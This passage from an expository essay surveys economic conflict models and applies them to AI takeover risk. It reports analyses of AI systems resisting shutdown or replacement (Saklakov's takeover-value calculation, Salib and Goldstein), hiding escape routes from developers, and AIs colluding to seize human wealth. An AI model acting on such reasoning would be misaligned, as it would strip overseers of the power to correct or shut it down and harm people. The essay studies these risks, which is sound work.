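She could take all the eggs and no bread, or all the bread and one egg, but not all of both.

If Ann could seize food but not trade, she would take 2 eggs and 2⅔ loaves. But she and Ben could then both gain by trading, so they would trade if they could. How they share the gain depends on who can set the terms. If Ben can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, he keeps the whole gain, so Ann can do no better than to seize the same food as she would without trade.

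If Ann sets the terms, she does better by first taking a basket she likes less. She takes 1 egg and all 4 loaves, which leaves Ben with 3 eggs and no bread. This is the worst she can do to him. To get some bread back, he will accept a deal that leaves him with only ¾ of an egg and ¾ of a loaf.

| Stage | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann seizes her favourite basket | 2 eggs, 2⅔ loaves | 2 eggs, 1⅓ loaves | 5.33 | 2.57 |
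| They trade on Ben's terms | 2.31 of each | 1.69 of each | 5.33 | 2.60 |
| Ann seizes what hurts Ben most | 1 egg, 4 loaves | 3 eggs | 4 | 1.73 |
| They trade on Ann's terms | 3¼ of each | ¾ of each | 10.56 | 1.73 |

So Ann gets almost twice as much by making a threat and then a deal as she does by seizing what she wants. Between these extremes, the more bargaining power she has, the more she seizes to hurt Ben rather than to feed herself. Houba and Luttens conclude that trade rarely begins at the jungle equilibrium, let alone ends there.

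One exception matters for Hudson's claim. If Ann can force any division of the food, she takes all of it, and Ben has nothing left to trade. In the example, Ann could happily consume all the food herself, but Ben keeps some because she can't take all of it, and she needs him alive to make the deal that suits her best.

Ann's harsh threat works because she has to carry it out before the bargaining starts. If she could seize food again after the talks broke down, she would take her favourite basket rather than the one that hurts Ben most, and he would know it. Once they have a deal, she has no reason to break it, because nothing she can seize is worth more to her.

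### An AI that will not build a stronger one

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses the jungle model to study an AI that wants to make paperclips. Gans ranks humans by strength and lets a stronger agent take from any number of weaker ones. If the AI is stronger than every human and could always use more resources, the only equilibrium is one in which it takes everything. Gans calls the proof trivial and omits it.

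Next, Gans makes the AI start weak and spend resources to gain strength. If there are ten people with 10 units of resources each, and the AI must spend 4 units to become strong enough to rob each further person, it spends 40, takes 100 and keeps 60. If it had to spend 15 units to rob the last and strongest person, it would stop at nine people, because it would keep 54 units rather than 49. In general, the AI takes everything if each gain in strength brings in more resources than it spends on that gain. Because the AI starts with nothing, it must also be able to get resources from the weakest people without spending any, perhaps by persuasion.

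Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem with such a specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would become stronger than its employer and spend all the resources on gaining more power, leaving none for paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does employ AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because they are too weak to rob it. The paperclip AI therefore stays weak and has to get its resources through voluntary trade. Taking everything would still be best for this AI if it were strong enough, but becoming strong enough is not worth the risk.

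One objection is that the paperclip AI could give the helper the goal of handing over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the helper could never be sure its work was finished. Being switched off is irreversible, so the helper would keep gathering power just in case.

The argument depends on the helper being a separate agent. Gans accepts that an AI may take everything if it can improve itself directly and keep its goals. He repeats this in VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, and says the same of an AI that can be certain of controlling its helpers. He thinks the greater danger is a human who builds an AI to acquire power.

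The AI could switch on the helper without being certain that the helper will hand everything over. Doing so is a gamble, like an attack that can fail, and an AI that gets little from trade may accept even a small chance of success. Gans gets his result by assuming that the helper is certain to betray the AI.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes a similar argument and thinks it should lower estimates of existential risk. But he warns that an AI that never improved itself could still cause a catastrophe in many other ways, such as by hacking, deceiving people or controlling weapons.

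## Choosing between production and arms

In the jungle model, being strong and taking from others use up no resources. Real attackers and defenders usually have to give something up, since time spent making spears can't be spent baking bread. Economists call this the choice between guns and butter. In models built around it, nobody's property is secure, but taking it uses up resources.

### Half of everything

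Suppose Ann and Ben each have 10 hours, and an hour makes either one loaf or one spear. All the bread goes into a common pool, and each of them gets a share of it equal to their share of the spears. If each has resources *R* and turns an amount *g* of them into arms, then

Ann's bread = gₐ / (gₐ + g_b) × (2R − gₐ − g_b)

where gₐ is Ann's arms and g_b is Ben's. If neither makes any spears, assume they split the bread evenly and have 10 loaves each. This is not an equilibrium, because Ann could make a single spear, own all the spears there are, and get all 19 loaves. Ben could do the same to her.

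To find the equilibrium, multiply out the formula. Ann's bread is 2R × gₐ / (gₐ + g_b), minus gₐ. One more spear costs her 1 through the second term and raises the first by about 2R × g_b / (gₐ + g_b)². At her best choice the two are equal. Ben is in the same position, so both choose the same *g*, and the condition becomes 2R / 4g = 1, or

g = R/2

Each therefore makes 5 spears and 5 loaves, and takes 5 loaves from the pool. Ann cannot get more by changing only her own choice. With 6 spears she would get 6/11 of 9 loaves, and with 4 she would get 4/9 of 11, about 4.9 loaves either way. Both put half their resources into arms that offset each other, so each eats R/2 instead of R.

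We can also read Ann's share as her chance of winning a fight for all the bread. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that the two readings are equivalent for people who are indifferent to risk. The fight need not happen, since arms also work as a threat.

### How much a lead in arms is worth

So far, someone with twice as many spears as her rival gets twice as much bread. The usual contest function allows for other possibilities by raising each side's arms to a power *m*, called *decisiveness*:

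Ann's chance of winning = gₐᵐ / (gₐᵐ + g_bᵐ)

When the two sides are equally armed, one more spear raises Ann's chance of winning by about m/4g. Multiplied by the pool of 2(R − g) loaves, this has to equal the half-loaf she loses by baking one loaf less. The equilibrium is then

g = mR / (1 + m)

and each side eats R / (1 + m). The table shows what this means when each has 10 hours.

| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with twice the rival's arms | Spears each makes | Loaves each eats |
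|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 67% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 94% | 8 | 2 |

We can read *m* as a measure of how little luck matters. Suppose each side's performance in battle is its arms multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a proof that, for a particular kind of randomness, this gives the formula above, with a higher *m* when chance plays a smaller part. Technology can also change *m*. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that it was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

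These are informed guesses. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions, though economists routinely estimate production functions. Nobody can look up the value of *m* for tanks, let alone for weapons that do not exist yet.

### The paradox of power

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer or smaller contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones in such contests, even though the rich can afford more arms. His explanation was that poorer or smaller contestants have reason to put a larger part of what they own into fighting.

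If Ann has 14 hours, Ben has 6, and *m* is 1, they make 5 spears each, because an extra spear reduces the common pool by one loaf and wins the same amount of bread whichever of them makes it. Ben spends five-sixths of his time on spears and Ann a little more than a third of hers. The pool holds 10 loaves, and each gets 5. If property were secure, Ann would have 14 and Ben 6, so insecurity leaves Ann nine loaves worse off and Ben only one.

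Ben can match Ann only while he has enough hours. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the poorer side's resources must be more than m / (m + 2) of the richer side's, which is a third when *m* is 1 and two-thirds when *m* is 4. Below that, the poorer side puts everything into arms and still cannot match the richer side.

| Hours (Ann, Ben) | Decisiveness, *m* | Spears (Ann, Ben) | Loaves eaten (Ann, Ben) |
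|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 6 | 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 18, 2 | 1 | 4.3, 2 | 9.4, 4.3 |
| 14, 6 | 4 | 7.5, 6 | 4.6, 1.9 |
| 18, 2 | 4 | 3.8, 2 | 13.2, 1.0 |

If Ann has 18 hours, Ben has 2 and *m* is 1, Ann starts out nine times as rich as Ben but ends up with little more than twice as much bread. Ben gets more than double what he could have baked for himself. When *m* is 4, Ann ends up with nearly fourteen times as much as Ben. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side improves its relative position only if conflict is decisive enough. Even then, Ann eats less than the 18 loaves she would have under secure property, so even a much richer agent in this model would prefer that nobody could take anything.

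Being good at baking is a handicap in the same way. Suppose both have 10 hours again and *m* is 1, but Ann can bake four loaves an hour. She now gives up four loaves for each spear she makes, while Ben gives up only one, so he makes twice as many, about 8.3 to her 4.2. Together they bake 25 loaves, and he gets two-thirds of them, or nearly 17. He would have had 10 if property were secure.

Skaperdas sees this pattern in the invasions from Central Asia, whose peoples produced little but conquered richer, settled states from Rome to China. He also cites Francisco Gonzalez's work on when a country would turn down a better technology, even a free one, because adopting it would leave the country with less to consume.

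Both results have exceptions. More resources generally do bring more power if people are averse to risk, or if the two sides produce different goods that are worth more together. Skaperdas adds that in practice the more productive side is sometimes also the more powerful one.

### Staying unarmed, or only defending

In these examples nobody stays unarmed, but that is partly because of the formula. If Ben has no spears, Ann's first one wins her everything, however low *m* is. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a contest in which the *difference* between the two sides' arms matters instead of the ratio:

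Ann's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g_b − gₐ)))

Here *k* measures how much each extra weapon helps. If *k* is 0.1, having one spear when Ben has none raises Ann's chance of winning only from 50% to 52.5%. She would expect 52.5% of 19 loaves, slightly less than the 10 she gets without the spear. If she spent all 10 hours on spears, she would have a 73% chance of winning Ben's 10 loaves, which is worth 7.3. So neither arms, even though only self-interest stops them. With equal resources, peace without arms is an equilibrium whenever k × R is at most 1.

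Skaperdas showed in 1992 that agents without property rights may stay unarmed in this way, and that one may arm while the other does not. In the second case, the unarmed agent can lose most of its output. Suppose *k* is still 0.1 and Ann again bakes four loaves an hour, but Ben now makes only spears and expects to take 73% of her 40 loaves. Ann keeps baking because making each spear would mean baking four fewer loaves, and the spear would win back fewer than three. She gets 10.8 loaves and Ben gets 29.2, but he needs her alive to bake them.

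Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim separated attack from defence in 1995. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose that only Ann can attack, and that Ben can spend some of his 10 hours on a wall before she decides whether to make spears. She captures a share of his bread equal to

θ × spears / (θ × spears + wall)

where θ says how effective a spear is against an hour's worth of wall. If θ is a quarter, Ben needs only 2 hours of wall. Ann's first spear would then win her at most one of his 8 loaves, which is what it costs her to make, so she doesn't attack. Ben has lost 2 loaves to the need for security but none to Ann.

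If θ is 4, a wall strong enough to deter Ann would take him 8 hours and leave him with 2 loaves. He does better if he spends 5 hours on a weaker wall and accepts being robbed. Ann then makes 1.25 spears and takes half of his 5 loaves, so he keeps 2.5. Peace therefore depends on whether protecting things takes less work than taking them, which could differ from one kind of property to another.

### How anarchy breaks down

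So far, Ann and Ben could lose bread in a fight, but they would still have all their hours the next year. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer considered fights over the resources themselves, such as land. He defined anarchy as any situation in which parties can seize and hold resources by force, without control by a higher authority. His examples include struggles between nations, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He argued that anarchy can be a stable order rather than chaos, with several armed parties keeping their resources for a long time.

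It lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if each party's income is above the minimum it needs to survive.

To see why decisiveness matters, suppose Ann has 11 fields and Ben has 9. Each year both put the same share of their harvest into arms, then fight to redivide the 20 fields. The ratio of Ann's fields to Ben's next year is this year's ratio raised to the power *m*. The table shows how many of the 20 fields Ann holds.

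| Year | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 11 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 11 | 19.2 |

In this example, Ann's lead disappears if *m* is below 1. If *m* is above 1, her extra land lets her build enough extra arms to win still more, and within five years Ben has almost nothing. Economists who use contest functions typically assume that *m* is no higher than 1. According to Skaperdas and Vaidya, this is to ensure that an equilibrium exists. The assumption is mathematically convenient, but it also means that much of the economics of conflict leaves out the case in which one side is most likely to end up with everything.

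The income condition can fail even when arms are not very decisive. In the common pool of bread example, if *n* people have 10 hours each, each of them eats 10 / (1 + m(n − 1)) loaves in equilibrium. If *m* is 1, three people get 3.3 loaves each and four get 2.5. If everybody needs 3 loaves to live, the pool can support only three people when *m* is 1 and five when *m* is 0.5. Any others starve, even if nobody planned their deaths, because everyone spends too much time on arms.

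Hirshleifer expected failed anarchy to turn into either *amorphy* or something more organised, such as a hierarchy. Under amorphy, nobody holds territory and everyone uses up resources as they find them, like fish in the open sea. In the example, the shift towards one owner leads to hierarchy.

This result is the closest economics comes to predicting that one agent will remove the rest. Unlike in Hudson's model, nobody starts out with a special power to kill. Ann needs only a small lead and a desire for more land. But a hierarchy usually has people at the bottom of it. Ben loses his fields, and whether he survives depends on whether he can live without them or Ann has some use for him. Ann and Ben also started out almost equal, and if they had been exactly equal, either could have lost. A high *m* therefore makes their situation dangerous without making it attractive to either of them.

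Papazyan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where families build up power over generations, and power raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources. A society can approach equality, oligarchy or dictatorship. In large societies with unchecked competition, power and resources generally end up with a few families, though not necessarily with one.

### Objections to the breakdown

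Hirshleifer treats each party as a single actor, but each soldier in an army would rather let others do the fighting. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, added this problem to the model and got the opposite result. Groups keep both producing and fighting even when decisiveness is above 1 and their members need high incomes. The balance becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises or when the groups differ in how efficiently they fight.

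This is a good reason not to apply Hirshleifer's threshold directly to countries or gangs. It is less reassuring if an AI runs many copies of itself, as Hudson imagines. If the copies all had the same goal, none of them would gain by leaving the fighting to the others, so they would be much more like Hirshleifer's single actor.

Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, agreed that violent anarchy is fragile but objected that Hirshleifer had ignored the peaceful kind. Hirshleifer accepted that all parties could gain from a peaceful agreement, but held that nobody could enforce one without a superior authority. Dowd replied that people can enforce agreements themselves. Medieval merchants ran their own courts, and people soon stopped dealing with any trader who defied a ruling. One fish merchant, John of Homing, sold herring that turned out to be mixed with sticklebacks and rotten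 fish, and he made good the loss to avoid ostracism.

Dowd's examples show that anarchy can be peaceful, and that the losses from fighting give people a motive to find something better. But the penalty worked on John because he needed other merchants, so it would be a weak threat against someone about to own all the fish.

### A large technological lead

In these models, better technology could make a side more productive, which on its own tends to make that side arm less. It could also raise *m*, which would bring anarchy closer to breaking down, or make one side's weapons better than the other's. Skaperdas and Vaidya represent this last possibility by multiplying one side's arms by ψ and the other's by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the first side's chance of winning when both have the same quantity of arms.

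Suppose an AI takes Ann's place, with 10 hours like Ben, and ψ is 0.99. With *m* at 1, Ben spends 9.1 hours on arms and the AI only 0.9. The AI wins 91% of the bread, but Ben has almost stopped baking, so there are only 10 loaves. The AI gets 9.1 of them, fewer than the 10 it would have if property were secure. As long as *m* is at least 1 and the two sides have equal hours and bake equally well, the AI gets fewer than 10 loaves at any ψ below 1. It gains from insecurity only if *m* is lower. With *m* at 0.5, it gets 12.7 loaves, because Ben finds it worthwhile to spend more than a third of his time baking.

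The AI cannot kill Ben in this model, but the figures show whether it would gain by doing so. Without him it would need no weapons and could bake 10 loaves. That is slightly more than the 9.1 it gets when *m* is 1, even though it would lose his labour, but 2.7 fewer than it gets when *m* is 0.5. If Ben had 10 fields that the AI could farm by itself, instead of 10 hours of labour, the AI would have 20 loaves after killing him, far more than it gets with him alive at either value of *m*.

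A lead in weapons is even more dangerous when the fight is over land. Suppose *m* is 0.5, low enough for Ann and Ben to live side by side in the earlier example, and both sides again put equal shares of their harvests into arms. If the AI would win two fights in three with equal arms, it ends up with 16 fields and Ben with 4. If it would win 99 in 100, Ben ends up with about one five-hundredth of a field. He could win back some land by putting more into arms, but he would then have even less time to grow food. So a large enough lead can leave the weaker side with too little income to live on, even where arms are not decisive enough for a small lead to grow.

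## When the stronger side prefers a settlement to war

In the examples with spears and bread, the two sides never negotiate, although both could often do better if they did. Fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, and they could avoid that loss by dividing it peacefully in the proportions they expect from a war. The political scientist Fearon (1995) wrote in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is that wars are destructive but keep happening. Something must prevent leaders from reaching bargains that would avoid the destruction.

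### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger side has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the stronger side and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 suits both. These splits make up the *bargaining range*. In general, the stronger side's share can lie anywhere from

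*p* − (its own cost) to *p* + (the weaker side's cost)

where *p* is its chance of winning and the costs are fractions of the prize. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

Risk aversion further widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If each side's utility is the square root of what it gets, and fighting uses up no resources, the stronger side would accept a certain 49 instead of a 0.7 chance of 100. The weaker side would accept 9 instead of its 0.3 chance of 100. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the stronger side between 49 and 91 to war.

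In the market with a kill switch, the AI took its share from trade as given, so a strong but poor AI had the most to gain by attacking. If the AI can bargain, people could offer it more. Suppose an AI with 1% of all wealth has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of that wealth. Each side expects to get 40% of the original wealth from war, so both would prefer a settlement that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. Bargaining prevents the war, but people may have to hand over much of what they own.

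Fearon assumes that there is one true chance of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that neither side likes gambling, and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but Fearon points out that states can usually pay each other compensation, and that mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that a lottery with the same odds as the war, but without the destruction, is better than war for both sides even if they cannot divide the prize and even if they enjoy risk. But the loser of the lottery may decide to fight anyway.

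### When victory is certain

Now suppose the stronger side is certain to win, at a cost of 2. War is worth 98 to it, so it will reject any split that leaves the weaker side more than 2. If the stronger side can set the terms, it can demand the whole prize, and the weaker side does best to surrender it, because in a war it would lose the prize anyway and bear its own costs as well.

In a settlement, the weaker side can keep at most what it could expect to win by fighting, before subtracting its own costs, plus what fighting would cost the stronger side. That limit was 30 + 10 = 40 in the first example. Here it is 0 + 2 = 2, because a side with no chance of winning can keep at most what fighting would cost the stronger side.

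Hudson's AI is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, so the humans in that model have nothing to bargain with. Fearon's argument is therefore compatible with the theorem. It gives the strong a reason to avoid war but no reason to leave the weak anything. The weak can, however, increase the losses the strong would suffer in conquering them. If they could raise those losses from 2 to 15, they could keep as much as 15, even though they would still be certain to be defeated in a war.

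### Hidden strength

Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. In one of Fearon's examples, they dispute $100, war costs each side $20, and both feel sure of victory. Each then demands at least $80, so no split can satisfy both. They could correct their estimates by comparing what they know, but each side gains by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

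Sometimes a side cannot reveal its strength without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not have convinced the Russians by announcing this, and that explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

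An AI that had found a way to escape its developers' control would have the same problem. It could not bargain by revealing the escape route, because the developers would then close it.

### Promises that one side will break

Even two sides that agree about everything may be unable to make a deal, because one of them will later be able and willing to break it. Fearon illustrates this *commitment problem* with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't solve the problem, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

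The gunslingers' problem arises whenever the advantage of striking first is large enough. Suppose two equal sides dispute the prize of 100, fighting costs each of them 10, and whichever attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning. Attacking first is worth 60 to either side, so each would need at least 60 to keep the peace, but there is only 100 to share. If the first attacker's chance were 0.55, each would need only 45 and peace would be possible. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. In 1914, European leaders thought the advantage of striking first was extremely large, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

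A shift in power is more dangerous. Suppose a prize of 100 is available this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both. The stronger side has a 0.9 chance of winning now but only a 0.4 chance next year, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to the stronger side.

If the declining side keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year, the rising side will have a 0.6 chance of winning, so it will accept no less than 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, which leaves at most 50 for the declining side. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 50 = 150 to the declining side, so it attacks now, starting a *preventive war*.

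Both sides could do better than war this year. The rising side expects only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from fighting now, so it would be willing to promise its opponent all of this year's prize and 75 of next year's, which would leave it with 25 and its opponent with 175. But next year it could get 50 by fighting, so it would break the promise, and both sides know this in advance.

In general, according to Powell, such wars happen when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than peace would save. In the example, that amount grows by 40, from 10 to 50, while peace saves only the 20 that war would waste. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, the amount would grow by 20, from 10 to 30. That equals the saving, so the declining side could do as well from peace as from war. A deal is therefore possible when the shift in power is small, but it may not be when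 the shift is large and rapid.

A declining side may choose war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. German leaders before the First World War worried about the growth of Russian power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany or Austria. A Russian promise to hold back would have meant little once Russia was strong enough to ignore it. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it may have made Germany more willing to risk one.

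A rising side can sometimes avoid a preventive war by limiting its own strength. In earlier centuries, a European state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon thinks this practice served to avoid such wars.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because Finnish leaders thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which such fears do not lead to war as long as each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. The side that is gaining strength asks for a little more each time, and the other is never worse off agreeing than fighting, so it avoids war but can lose a great deal without ever having a good moment to resist. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of all benefits and both sides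 are very patient, one concession would have to shift the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

### Are humans or AIs in decline?

If AI systems are improving faster than people's ability to control them, humans are the side in decline and have the motive for a preventive attack, which could mean shutting down powerful systems while they still can. They would have this motive even if they were sure no AI would ever attack them, since they might still expect worse terms later.

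A particular AI system may also be in decline, because its developer can retrain or replace it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company would much rather have a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than one whose goals overlap by 40%. The system with less overlap can expect the company to replace it, so it has a reason to resist before then if it wants to achieve its goals.

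Two sides in a contest cannot both be in decline, since one side's chance of winning rises as the other's falls. But this contest has at least three parties: humans, the present AI and its successors. Humans may be losing ground to AI in general while the present AI loses ground to its successors. Humans and the present AI would then both have reasons to act early.

Humans also do not act as the single side that Fearon's model assumes. A company that stopped its own AI would lose revenue while its competitors carried on. Humanity could therefore be in decline without any one company having a good reason to act.

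### When peace costs more than war

Peace can be expensive if each side has to keep deterring the other. Suppose two equal sides split 100 a year evenly, and each spends 20 of its share on arms, leaving 30. If they use those arms to fight this year, the war destroys half of this year's 100 and the winner takes the other half. After that, the winner gets the full 100 every year and doesn't need arms.

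War gives each side an expected 5 this year (25, which is half of the remaining 50, minus the 20 already spent on arms) and 50 in every later year. Compared with peace, that is 25 less this year and 20 more in each later year. At a discount factor of 0.5, the later gains are worth 20 today, less than the 25 lost, so neither side attacks. At 0.9 they are worth 180, so both would rather fight.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) concluded that caring more about the future can make a side prefer war, even when nobody misjudges anyone's strength, because eliminating a rival saves the cost of arming against it later. Patience led the landlord to leave his tenant's savings alone because the tenant paid rent, whereas a rival who has to be deterred is an expense. Both sides would do best if both disarmed but, as with Ann's and Ben's dogs, neither dares to go first.

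Powell gives a real case of the same problem. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but he was worried about paying for it forever.

This is one of the better arguments for killing people as well as taking their goods, since the attacker gains even if the victims own nothing. But it applies only while the victims are expensive to deter, and permanently disarming them would save as much as killing them.

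### An AI that people may switch off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that has to decide whether to live with the threat of shutdown. The AI gets a reward of 1 in each period while it is running. If it stays under human control, there is a chance *p* in each period that people will switch it off for good. It can instead take over, which always succeeds. This costs it *C* and the current period's reward, but nobody can switch it off afterwards. If γ is its discount factor, its options are worth

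staying under control = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

taking over = γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

The table shows the most it would pay to take over.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown each period | Value of staying under control | Value of taking over, before the cost *C* | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | none |

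A patient AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown in each period, whereas an impatient AI facing a 50% risk would not take over even if it had to give up no reward to do so.

This AI is not trying to take anyone's goods. If people never switched it off, staying under control would be worth 100 to the patient AI and taking over at most 99, so it would have no reason to rebel. If it loses 10 by taking over, it stays peaceful as long as the chance of shutdown is below about 1 in 800 per period. Saklakov also considers an AI that loses a great deal of utility by harming or disobeying people, and that AI never takes over.

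The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters. If a failed attempt instead ends in shutdown, then with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk, the AI needs about a 51% chance of success before a takeover is worth trying, even if the attempt itself uses up no resources.

Saklakov then lets people respond, and concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by taking over. Otherwise people expect an attack and try to shut the AI down first, and the AI, expecting this, has no reason to cooperate. This is close to the gunslingers' problem. But the model leaves out bargaining, so it doesn't rule out a deal. Suppose the patient AI would lose 40 in taking over, which leaves the takeover worth 59. People could match that by raising the AI's reward under control by 17.5%. They would have to convince the AI that the higher reward would continue. This is a commitment problem, and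 also a legal one if the law doesn't let an AI hold people to a promise. Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs to future work, but conjectures that a single one with a reason to seize power could destabilise the rest.

### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that the law could help. At present an AI system is its owner's property, and no court would enforce a contract on its behalf. They model the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the humans' payoff first.

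| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

A peace treaty would not solve this, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI would not add much either, since it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving it a right not to be shut down, but people could not credibly promise to respect this right as AIs became more capable. The right also makes the AI better off only by making humans worse off. In the table, each side needs more than 4 from peace to prefer it to a surprise attack, but peace is worth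 only 6 in total, so no split gives both sides enough.

Trade can increase the total available to both sides. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A summary published by the Institute for Law & AI adds that nation-states have such rights too. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both parties better off. If property rights let the AI keep what it earned, it would have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

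Suppose future trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, so that each gets 6. The law still can't enforce a promise not to attack, but a side that expects the other to keep the peace no longer gains by attacking, because attacking would give it only 4.

Peace is still not guaranteed. A side that expects an attack gets 1 by fighting and 0 by keeping the peace, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Fearon thinks a small number of states could easily avoid this kind of trap by talking to each other. The more serious problem is that the prisoner's dilemma returns if trade adds less than 1 to each side's payoff. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something worth selling for longer than many assume, even if AIs become better at every task.

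Rights could also make AIs stronger. Giving them computing power in trade may shift the balance of power, as the Finns feared ceding the islands would. Salib and Goldstein reply that wherever the rights have any effect, they should reduce the danger on balance, because they make peace so profitable. This is persuasive if the profits from trade last, but less so if they will soon run out, because an AI could then trade peacefully until it was strong enough to be sure of winning.

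### Getting rich within the law

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued in forum posts and comments that even a powerful AI with goals unlike ours would usually do better by acquiring resources lawfully than by attempting a takeover. An AI that wanted paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on them. The more skilled it was, the more it could earn. A takeover might fail, and even planning one is risky, because each additional ally makes discovery more likely.

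Barnett also thinks human weakness could make people safer. If people can't threaten AIs, AIs don't need to remove them, just as Jeff Bezos doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. This is a good answer to the fear that AIs will kill people in self-defence, but an AI could still want people's land or energy.

Barnett answers that AIs would have reason to avoid setting a precedent for confiscation. They would depend on secure property to make long-term plans, and today's AI will be obsolete when better ones arrive. If AIs seized the wealth of people who were no longer productive, each AI would have to worry about being next. Barnett thinks this concern is one reason countries with good institutions do not confiscate the savings of everyone over 80. He expects AIs, rather than humans, to enforce the law in the long run, under legal systems descended from our own.

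Critics object that AIs could agree among themselves to take humans' resources and divide them. If AIs produced everything and humans lived on income from property, the AIs would only have to coordinate to stop paying that income.

Suppose ten AIs have 9 units of wealth each and humans have 10 units in total. Robbing the humans would give each AI one more unit. But if the robbery made each AI more than 10% likely to lose everything to the others later, each would do better to leave the humans alone. The agreement therefore has to protect its own members, including those that later become weak.

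Barnett doubts that AIs could manage this. They would differ greatly in ability, so there might be no obvious reason to draw the line between humans and AIs rather than, say, between workers and property owners. A very large number of AIs would also find it hard to coordinate. His critics reply that many AIs might share the same goals and act as one. They add that once technology stopped advancing, AIs might be able to foresee later changes and make sure that none of them became the next target. Neither side has a model of how such an agreement would form or hold.

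How much people could keep would depend on how much it would cost to take it from them. Suppose AIs own 99% of all wealth and humans own 1%. If seizing the humans' share would cost the AIs 2% of all wealth in fighting and weaker property rights, they would gain by leaving it alone. If the AIs could coordinate well enough to cut that cost to 0.5%, they would gain by taking it.

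## Whether other agents are worth more alive

An attack can also leave the attacker worse off, because the attacker gets whatever the victims own today but loses everything they would have made later. This loss cannot arise in Hudson's market, where nobody makes anything.

### Bandits who stay and bandits who leave

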